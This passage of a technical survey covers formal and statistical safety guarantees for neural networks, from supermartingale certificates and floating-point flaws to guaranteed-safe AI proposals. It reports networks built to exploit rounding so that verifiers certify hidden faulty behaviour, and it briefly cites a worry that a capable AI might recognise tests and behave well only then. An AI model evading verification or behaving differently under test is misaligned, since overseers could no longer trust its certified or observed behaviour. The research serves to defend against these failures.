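Another assumption is that new weights are drawn at every time step, whereas a real system has one set of dynamics that the designers don't know. Suppose half of the posterior belongs to networks in which the chosen action moves the robot to the goal, and the other half to networks in which the robot stays where it is. If the weights are redrawn at each of ten steps, the robot reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%. If the same network is correct at every step, the probability is 50%. The calculated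 bound can therefore be far higher than the probability of success that follows from the posterior when the dynamics are fixed.

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the dynamics are known and free of noise but the controller is a Bayesian neural network that draws new weights at every step. Even a small chance of a dangerous draw at each step adds up over time. They therefore looked for a set of weights that can be drawn in any order, for an unlimited time, without making the system unsafe, and they trained a second network as a certificate of this. The controller then rejects every draw from outside the set. This altered controller is certain to be safe within the model, but the original controller has no such guarantee. The method also requires a weight distribution with a single peak.

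### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can cover an unlimited time even if the environment is random. It is a function h of the state that meets four conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- h(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- h(x) ≥ β in every unsafe state.
- E[h(x′)] ≤ h(x) in every state that is not unsafe.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β. The value of h is like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1/β chance of ever holding β.

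To see why, stop the system when it first enters an unsafe state. By the fourth condition, the expected value of h never rises, so after any number of steps it is still at most 1. The runs that have reached an unsafe state contribute at least β times their probability to this expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore

β · P(unsafe state reached by step n) ≤ 1.

This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. A process whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale.

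Consider a walk on the whole numbers that steps up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. It starts at 0, and 10 is the unsafe state. Take h(x) = 2ˣ. Then

E[h(x′)] = (1/3) · 2ˣ⁺¹ + (2/3) · 2ˣ⁻¹ = 2ˣ · (2/3 + 1/3) = 2ˣ,

so the expected value stays the same. Since h(0) = 1 and h(10) = 1,024, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 1/1,024. This is also the exact value, because the walk has a chance of 1/2 of ever getting one step higher than it is now, and it has to do so ten times.

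The certificate h(x) = 1.5ˣ is also valid but less precise. Its expected value falls by about 6% per step, and it gives a bound of 1/57.7, or 1.7%. The function h(x) = 3ˣ cannot be used as a certificate because its expected value rises.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, h has to fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average at every step before the goal. Since h starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, the expected number of steps before the system reaches either the goal or an unsafe state is at most 1/ε. The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − 1/β. Suppose the walk has to reach −5 before it reaches 10. The function 2ˣ does not fall on average, so it can't be used to prove that the walk reaches −5. Using 1.5ˣ gives a lower bound of 98.3% on the probability of success, and using 1.9ˣ raises the bound to 99.8%.

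### A network proposes, a verifier checks

For most systems, nobody can guess a suitable h. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to be the certificate, using the counterexample-guided training loop. The network learns from sample states and is penalised for violating the conditions and for giving a weak bound. The verifier, a solver for logical formulas, searches the whole state space for a violation, and the program adds any it finds to the samples. Training can use estimates of the expected value because the solver checks the exact conditions afterwards.

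They tested the loop on 17 small random programs, such as a robot moving next to a cliff, with networks of one to four neurons. An established method that looks for linear certificates found none for four of the programs. The networks gave clearly better bounds on six others and slightly worse ones on the remaining seven. For the robot near the cliff, the networks lowered the bound on the probability of falling from 45% to about 6%. The linear method took less than half a second per program, while the loop took from a few seconds to about four minutes.

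Even the better bounds can be far above the true probability. In another program, a robot starts at position 10 and moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability until it falls below 0. The linear certificate gives a bound of 9.9% on the chance of passing 100, and the best network gives 2.7%. But 1.618ˣ⁻¹⁰¹ is also a valid certificate, up to rounding, and it gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁹. The graph of a sum of three ReLU neurons has only a few straight pieces, so it cannot closely match this curve.

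Abate and colleagues analyse complete systems, but in 2023 Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić had already described a loop that also trains the controller. Such loops can check the conditions at the points of a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between. If the expected change in h varies by at most 20 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, then an expected fall of more than 0.2 at each grid point implies an expected fall at every state. A network with a steep slope needs a finer grid, so most examples have had few state variables.

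### Training the controller and its certificate together

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, adapt an interval-bound loss to systems that move continuously instead of in steps, such as aircraft. They divide the states into cells, bound h and its expected rate of change on each cell, and add up the worst possible violations of the conditions. If training brings this sum to zero, h is a valid certificate and no separate verifier is needed. The expected rate of change depends on the controller, so the same loss can also train the controller. All the results below are for a success probability of at least 95%, which requires β = 20.

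| Task | State variables | Cells | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certify a simple test system | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Certify a simple test system | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Certify a simple test system | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Certify a simple test system | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Train controller and certificate: pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Train controller and certificate: chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
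| Train controller and certificate: tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The aircraft, a model of NASA's XV-15, had to change from near-hover to forward flight. The trained controllers always succeeded in simulations. On the test system, an earlier continuous-time method ran out of memory with three variables. However, the limit of five variables applies only to certifying the test system, and joint training has reached three variables.

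For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions on random states instead of on cells. They adjust only the last layer of the certificate, so finding the best β is a linear program, and a sample-size rule limits how much of the state space can violate the conditions. For a test system with ten variables, a million samples took 94 seconds. The conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space, with a one-in-a-billion chance δ that this bound is wrong. If the conditions hold everywhere, the success probability is at least 99.9994%.

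That condition is a serious gap, because in ten dimensions a box that covers 0.013% of the volume can extend over 41% of the range of every variable. The system might pass through such a box on every run, and the controller might fail there every time. The 0.013% is a share of the sampled states, so it does not give a reach-avoid probability on its own.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, and usually also produces a value function. This is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step until it arrives. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that a suitable reward makes this function a certificate.

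Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 at every step in the goal region and stays there once it arrives. If it needs n more steps to get there, the value is γⁿ/(1 − γ). Subtracting this from the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls as the system approaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, this function equals 5.2 at seven steps from the goal, 4.7 at six steps and 0 in the goal. The theorems also cover random and continuous systems and more complicated tasks, such as visiting two places repeatedly while avoiding a third.

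The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid on which the robot sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight tasks, the researchers tested one policy that succeeds with probability one and one that doesn't. The certificate passed the check for all eight successful policies and failed it for the others, including one that succeeds 83% of the time. The method therefore can't certify a controller meant to succeed with probability 95%. The program could calculate the value function exactly on the grid, but it is an open question whether a neural network's approximation in a continuous space would pass the check.

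### Certificates for a limited time

If the system has a deadline, the certificate can depend on the number of steps left. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, look for functions R(x, k) that never exceed the reach-avoid probability. In the simplest case, R is at most 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere outside the goal when k = 0. For all other states,

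R(x, k) ≤ E[R(x′, k − 1)].

Comparing this step by step with the recursion for the exact probability shows that R(x, k) is a lower bound. The method allows small violations and subtracts them from the result. If the dynamics and R are polynomials, finding the best R for a given controller is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. But each step needs its own polynomial, and the worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps.

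Mazouz and colleagues also propose using a single function for all steps, which would take less computation. Their published conditions for it are too weak because they omit the requirement that R be 0 outside the goal when no steps are left. A system that never moves can meet these conditions with R = 1 at the start, so the conditions would certify that it reaches a goal it never reaches. The version with one function per step does not have this error.

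### State dimension and the assumed noise

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, argues that certificates can avoid the main weakness of dividing the states into cells, which is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. For the walk, one line of algebra covered infinitely many states. But checking a neural certificate often requires dividing the states into cells again, and in Kong and colleagues' results the number of cells grew from 607 to 342,208. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation make twelve state variables, and dividing each into ten would give 10¹² cells. None of the examples above has a complete guarantee for more than five state variables. Designers can sometimes leave variables out of the model, as with the aircraft, but the proof then covers only the simplified motion.

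All these probabilities also assume that the model's dynamics and noise are correct. If the walk steps up with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, its chance of ever reaching 10 is (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%, about 18 times the bound from 2ˣ. At 0.5, the walk is certain to reach 10. A looser certificate can protect against some of these errors. The expected value of 1.5ˣ does not rise for any upward probability up to 0.4, so its bound of 1.7% is valid for all of them. Designers who know only a range for the noise can still get a guarantee, provided the true value lies within that range.

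## From the verified model to the deployed system

The bound for the random walk failed when the walk stepped up more often than its model assumed. Certificates for neural networks also depend on assumptions, and a certificate can be correct even though one of these is false. To get from "a verifier has certified this network" to "this system will behave as intended", one needs at least five premises:

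1. The computer that runs the network computes the function that the verifier analysed.
2. The specification rules out the failures that matter.
3. The inputs in use come from the set or distribution named in the certificate.
4. If the network meets its specification, the system around it is safe.
5. A failure rate that is small per decision stays small over all the decisions the system makes.

(Doubt about whether the verifier made a mistake comes on top of these.)

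### The computation that runs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second whole number. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0,

because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Single precision, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, has the same problem from 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A neuron often adds up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

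Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can contradict a proof. They adjusted the brightness of test images until a complete verifier could only just prove robustness. Inside the perturbation balls around these images, they found inputs that PyTorch, a widely used library, classified differently. PyTorch can compute the same layer in several ways, each with its own rounding errors and therefore its own counterexamples.

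A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting interval contains the exact output, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that it may not contain the output of the deployed network. For example, when 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is computed from left to right, every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns the single value 2. A computer that instead adds each 1 separately to 2⁵³ loses both to rounding and returns 0.

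They then altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on numerical precision or on the order of additions, and tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten missed a change that reduced accuracy from 98.11% at the verifier's own precision to 0.11% at another. Six also missed a change that depended on the order of additions and took effect in one of eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in a third network, but that behaviour did not appear in any of the eight combinations, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger.

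The best evidence on how floating-point rounding affects certificates for ordinary networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that he and two colleagues had formally verified. On three normally trained image classifiers, it issued false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image. When he changed only the biases in the last two layers, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates. Rounding is therefore a much greater concern for a network from an untrusted source, where someone may have built it to exploit rounding, than for one the user has trained.

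Murray also provides a fix. A Lipschitz certificate requires the top score to lead each rival by more than L·r, where L limits how fast the lead can change and r is the radius of the ball of inputs. His certifier requires a lead of more than L·r + E, where E bounds the effect of rounding for every input in the ball. It can reduce E by running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring its internal values. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for networks that run in single precision.

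| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded, with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images are large compared with the certified radius, which makes E about as large as L·r. A network with the same architecture that recognizes handwritten characters lost only 1.2 percentage points. The repair causes no loss in double precision, but it leaves no input certified in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large networks.

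### Rounding in smoothing certificates

The theorem behind randomized smoothing assumes that the noisy copies of two neighbouring images largely overlap. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that rounding leaves traces of the original image in the last digits of its noisy copies. For a CIFAR-10 image and a neighbour that differs by at most two brightness steps per value, they estimate that a noisy copy of one has at most a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the other. A classifier they built to exploit these traces received a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, although each had an adversarial example within distance 1.

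Their repair draws the noisy brightness values directly as whole numbers, with probabilities computed to high precision. For ordinary smoothed networks, the certified accuracies barely changed. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the program reused the same noise for every image, and 31.7 seconds if it drew new noise each time. With reused noise, one unlucky sample can make many certificates false at once, but dividing δ among the certificates still limits the chance that any is false.

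Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can also inflate a radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples within the computed radius in up to 15% of their attacks on a digit network. That figure includes cases in which rounding also made the perturbation look shorter than it was. When they measured length strictly, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not sound, because the error depends on the data and the model.

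### Fixing the arithmetic and the model file

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem with the order of additions. It stores every value as a whole multiple of a small unit, and sums of whole numbers are the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. The fixed-point network may be less accurate, and designers have to verify this version rather than the original. Alternatively, they can keep floating-point arithmetic, fix the precision and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow the same order. This gives up some of the speed of parallel hardware, and a new processor or library can invalidate the proof.

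Even with perfect arithmetic, the verified network may differ from the one that runs. Developers usually convert a trained model into an exchange format before verifying it, and each conversion can change what the model computes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common exchange format, omits implementation details that a software-level verifier needs. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a single representation for both execution and verification, so no conversion between them is needed.

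If the verified network runs on someone else's computer, the operator could substitute a cheaper network. *TAO* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a protocol for disputing the operator's results. Correct runs of the same network differ slightly between machines because of rounding, so the protocol accepts any output within calculated rounding limits. A substitute whose outputs stay within those limits would pass.

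### What the specification leaves out

A network can be robust around an image it misclassifies. It can also be robust and correct within a perturbation ball and still fail on changes that people hardly notice. Suppose a handwritten "1" is a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The straight-line distance between the two images is √40 ≈ 6.3, about 21 times the radius of 0.3 in Murray's digit experiment. The maximum distance is the full 255 brightness steps, while certified training for colour photographs usually allows at most 8.

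Rotations have the same effect. *Science of Safe AI* adds rain, fog and objects that people have altered, and calls for guarantees that extend to threats not seen in training. A proof about a perturbation ball cannot provide such guarantees. A traffic-sign network can also give only the labels it was trained on, so it will mislabel a sign introduced after training. A robustness proof might show only that the network gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered picture of that sign.

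A more realistic set of changes can replace the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a second network, the generator, learns how a real change, such as a change in weather, alters images. A short list of numbers z controls the alteration, and the verifier considers every image that the generator can make from the original with a z of length at most α. Under favourable training conditions, a real altered image will probably lie within a small distance β of one of these, so the classifier must also be robust to changes of size β. The verifier must analyse two networks instead of one, and the proof does not cover changes that the generator never learned.

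Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that designers avoid writing a specification for perception and instead require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object, which is easy to state precisely. The proof then needs a model of the road and everyone on it. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to list all the relevant variables, and that if the model allows every conceivable behaviour, verification would report many failures that cannot happen in practice.

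### When the inputs change

A violation probability belongs to a distribution, so it can change even if the network doesn't. Suppose a camera network fails on 0.005% of pictures taken in dry weather and 0.1% of those taken in rain. If 5% of pictures show rain, the violation probability is

0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

In a rainy season with 40% wet pictures, it rises to 0.00043, more than four times a tolerance of 0.0001, even though the network has no new faults.

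A designer can allow for such shifts in advance. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the violation probability grows by at most a factor of c. Here c is 0.40/0.05 = 8, so the new probability is at most about 0.0008. This works only for conditions that the original distribution included. If it contained no fog, no finite c covers the foggy pictures, and the method gives no useful bound.

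*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the average loss on new inputs, which is useful if they are close to the old ones. If a proof shows that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the shift moves inputs by a distance W on average, the average loss rises by at most L·W. With L = 1, W = 0.05 and an original average loss of 0.02, the new average is at most 0.07. As in training for probabilistic robustness, this limits the error rate to about 10%. But fog that changes each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.1 moves the image by 5.5, and the bound on the error rate then exceeds 100%. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and users have to supply W.

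The available fix is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers look for assumptions that suffice for the guarantee and that the system can monitor efficiently. For example, a car could count wet pictures and slow down when their share exceeds the certified limit. The drawback is that the car drives more slowly or hands over control more often.

Rare changes are harder to catch. Suppose one picture in 10,000 now shows a new kind of vehicle, and the network always fails on it. This adds 0.0001 to the violation probability, enough to double it. The system has to process about 30,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of encountering the vehicle at least once, and over that many pictures it fails three times on average. The monitor also has to detect that something is wrong, although, as *Science of Safe AI* notes, it usually doesn't have access to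 the right answer.

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining, which produces a new network that needs its own certificate. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, certifying the new network takes about 69,000 clean samples from the new distribution. With weekly updates, keeping the chance of any false certificate in a year below 0.001 takes about 109,000 fresh samples per update, or 5.6 million a year. A proof needs no fresh samples, but the verifier must run again after every change to the weights.

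### From the network to the system it controls

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network always brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the network waits until the last permitted moment to brake, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. This can happen even though the network meets its specification, because the specification doesn't account for how the car moves.

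The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation, since each concerns a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other if one followed the advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys at once, and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

Their method rounds each situation to a grid before the network receives it. This leaves finitely many inputs, so the method can run the network on each one it needs. It starts from the unsafe situations and works backwards one second at a time to find every situation that could have led to them. It stops when no earlier situation remains or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins. If the method finds a dangerous encounter, it replays that encounter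 without the rounding.

The program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was too slow to avoid a fast intruder. In another, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that brought it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction.

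Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, but designers could deploy the rounded version instead, probably with a small loss of performance. The original system failed at 964 feet per second, just below this speed range.

They also compared the method with random testing. For aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters were unsafe, or about one in 88,000. Even in 150 million simulations, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in an unsafe encounter, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. Neither result measures the risk in real airspace, because the simulations drew speeds and directions uniformly.

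*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to prove safety for the whole loop and for an unlimited time. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule already proved safe that lists the permitted actions in every situation. In the braking example, suppose the car makes one decision per second. If it coasts for a second, it travels 20 metres and then needs another 25 to stop, so the envelope permits coasting only if the gap exceeds 45 metres. Since every permitted decision leaves enough room to stop, the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. A network verifier then only has to prove that the network always chooses a permitted action.

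They applied this to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, two networks were safe and six were not. Proving safety took about 20 minutes for each safe network, and mapping all the unsafe regions took about four to five and a half hours for each of the others. In one example, the system had told the aircraft to climb and then told it to descend, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, even the two safe networks had failures. The results exclude the advisory "clear of conflict".

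The method requires a proven envelope, which exists for few tasks, and the largest network verified with it had 270 ReLUs. For a larger network, the same envelope can serve as a run-time monitor that replaces any forbidden action with a safe one, such as braking. This protects the system even if the network has faults, provided that a safe action is always available and the monitor receives correct measurements. If a camera network estimates the distance to the obstacle, designers have to bound its errors, which again requires a specification for perception.

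### A small rate over many decisions

A violation probability of 0.0001 per decision means 100 expected failures in a million decisions. A system that makes one decision per camera frame, at 30 frames a second, reaches a million decisions in just over nine hours. The expected number of failures is 100 whether or not they are related, but the probability of having none depends heavily on how they are related.

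If the failures are independent, the number will almost certainly lie between 70 and 130. But if the decisions come in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the decisions in each group either all fail or all succeed, for example because neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, there is a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of at least 1,000.

Whether errors occur in groups also affects how much harm they do. A braking system might be misled only when three pictures in a row are wrong. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.0001, the probability of this at any given moment is 10⁻¹². But if the errors are caused by glare from a low sun, which can spoil all three pictures, the probability may be close to 0.0001.

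If each decision has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is at most n·p, however the failures are related. To keep this bound below 1% for a million decisions, p must be less than 10⁻⁸, which takes about 690 million samples without a failure to certify at 99.9% confidence. Testers can avoid needing so many samples by sampling whole trips instead of single decisions. After 6,905 independent trips without a failure, they can be 99.9% confident that at most one trip in 1,000 contains one, even if failures cluster within trips. But each sample requires a whole trip, and a million trips could still include 1,000 with a failure.

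A thousand cars with the same network share one certificate, so the failure chance δ does not average out over the fleet. If the certificate is false, it is false for every car. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a fault in the decision-making of a whole fleet can do far more harm than one bad driver. Operators can limit the harm by installing each new version on a few cars first, but the other cars then keep the old version's faults for longer.

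## Whether such guarantees can carry an argument for safety

Before a system that could kill people goes into service, someone has to argue that it is safe enough. For civil aircraft, engineers usually aim for a system to fail catastrophically at most once in a billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, showed that testing alone cannot establish a rate that low.

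### A billion hours of testing

A system that fails at a constant rate λ per hour survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). If the target is a rate below one failure per billion hours, a system that only just misses it still has a 37% chance of running for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a system meets the target would take 6.9 billion hours of testing without a failure.

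Bayes' rule does not help someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after T hours without a failure, this person should give the system about an even chance of surviving another T hours.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate, but only if joint failures are known to be rare. If two units each fail in one hour out of 31,600 and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing the single-unit rate at 99.9% confidence takes 25 years of operation, which a few dozen copies can complete in a year. But if just 1% of failures affect both units, the joint rate is more than 300 times the target. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume independence, and showing by test that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing for the original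 target.

### What a proof adds

A proof can support a claim about all future hours at once. An assessor who has examined a proof and all its premises might be 99.9% sure that the system will never fail. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst about the remaining 0.1%. Even under that assumption, the probability of a failure in the next hour falls to one in a billion after 368,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred copies of the system can complete in five months.

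An assessor who is only 90% sure that the system is perfect needs 39 million hours of operation, or 45 years with a hundred copies running in parallel, and an assessor who cannot justify any probability of perfection gets no bound.

Proofs and priors can therefore close the gap only if somebody can justify being 99.9% sure. The argument from a certificate to a safe system has at least five premises. If five such premises are each 99.9% probable, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 0.5%.

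### The guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to make arguments of this kind. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
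- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is needed because harm depends on outcomes, and a specification for the network alone covers only its outputs. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Ideally, the acceptable level of risk should be decided through collective deliberation.

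Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
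| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite search has left uncovered, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Branch and bound with a running total reaches level 9 for its stated input distribution. Multilevel splitting is closer to level 6. The zero-failure rule is hard to place on this scale because its bound holds for a finite sample, but only with confidence 1 − δ.

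A high grade for one component cannot make up for a low grade for another. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, so even a short, readable proof about it would leave people unsure what they had proved.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support modest claims. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The zero-failure rule gives 63% confidence in that claim. The claim also assumes that other drivers behave as before, and they may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only then. Their examples of what developers could soon prove are narrow, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

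### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics such as Dickson (2024) hold that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough to prove things about it. For example, a chatbot may be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on the listener's health, finances, family and much else. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

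One reply is that the guarantee can account for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this bound is 37%. A 99% guarantee over a million steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸, which is as hard to confirm by observation as an equally small failure rate.

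The problem of testing the system has thus become one of testing the model. This can still be progress, because developers can test a model on existing records without endangering anyone, and can use the same model for many systems. But the records don't include situations that only the new AI system will cause, and Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume such situations will occur.

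They also suggest that the model allow a set of human behaviours and that the proof cover each one. Fewer systems pass this stricter test, as Teuber and colleagues found when they let the intruding aircraft climb or descend.

Another, less convincing reply is that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The AI's model may be spread over billions of weights that nobody can audit. A proof also needs correct predictions for every course of events that the system might set off, not just the one that a plan relies on.

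Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true, and a good answer to anyone who would rely on informal judgement instead, but it does not show that a proof is worth the effort. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, even a perfect proof does not reduce that chance, and a monitor or tighter limits on what the system may do might reduce the risk more. The critics' objection is strong when the system is a general assistant, but weak when it is a DNA synthesiser.

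### A bound when the right model is uncertain

Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that does not require choosing one model. They start from a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability P(i). Every theory predicts the observations and also the probability of harm in a situation x, which can include an action that the AI proposes. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as data arrive. Let i* be the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every x:

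P(harm at x | i*) ≤ the largest value, over all theories i, of P(i | data) · P(harm at x | i) / (δ · P(i*)).

The proof resembles the one for supermartingale certificates. If theory i* is true, the expected value of 1/P(i* | data) never rises. Since 1/P(i* | data) starts at 1/P(i*), with probability at least 1 − δ it never exceeds 1/(δ · P(i*)), which means the true theory's posterior never falls below δ · P(i*). The true theory is one of the theories over which the bound takes a maximum, so the bound follows. Because the bound holds at all times simultaneously, an operator can check it before every action without dividing δ among the checks.

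For example, let δ = 0.01 and P(i*) = 0.1, so that δ · P(i*) = 0.001. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9999 and predicts harm with probability one in a million, while a rival has a posterior of 0.0001 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The leading theory contributes 0.1% and the rival 5%, so the bound is 5%.

A sharper version drops every theory whose posterior is below a cut-off and takes the highest harm probability among the rest. With the cut-off just under 0.001, the rival is dropped and the bound is one in a million. There is still a 1% chance, δ, that the data are misleading. To bring the total risk near one in a billion, δ has to be about that small, which lowers the cut-off to 10⁻¹⁰.

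A few dozen observations can be enough to reach such a cut-off. If each observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under the rival, and both start with equal probability, 34 are enough. Evidence about theories can accumulate much faster than failure-free hours. But some theories agree about everyday events and differ only about a rare disaster. Everyday data can't distinguish between them, so the pessimistic theory keeps its share of the posterior and the bound stays high for any action that might trigger the disaster.

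The theorem also assumes that the true theory is in the set. If it is not, the bound gives no guarantee. A larger set is more likely to include the true theory, but it usually gives each theory a smaller prior, which lowers the cut-off. The user has to supply a lower limit on P(i*) without knowing which theory is true. Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and δ does not cover approximation error.

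### Statistical guarantees for the component and the system

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems that learn. They say that formal verification does not scale to the networks in use, and that test-coverage measures borrowed from software engineering, such as the share of neurons the tests activate, correlate only weakly with faults.

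According to a 2023 estimate, methods based on approximate bounds could handle networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons. Current tools handle far larger networks, but only for small changes to single images, so they still can't verify the behavior of a whole car in city traffic.

They instead seek statistical guarantees at two levels. At the system level, engineers state a requirement about the order of events, for instance that the car always stops before it reaches a pedestrian, and test the complete system in simulation and in use. At the component level, they analyse the network and a monitor that rejects doubtful decisions, separately from the rest of the system. The guarantee at each level has the form "the error is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ", and the system's requirement refers to the component's guarantee.

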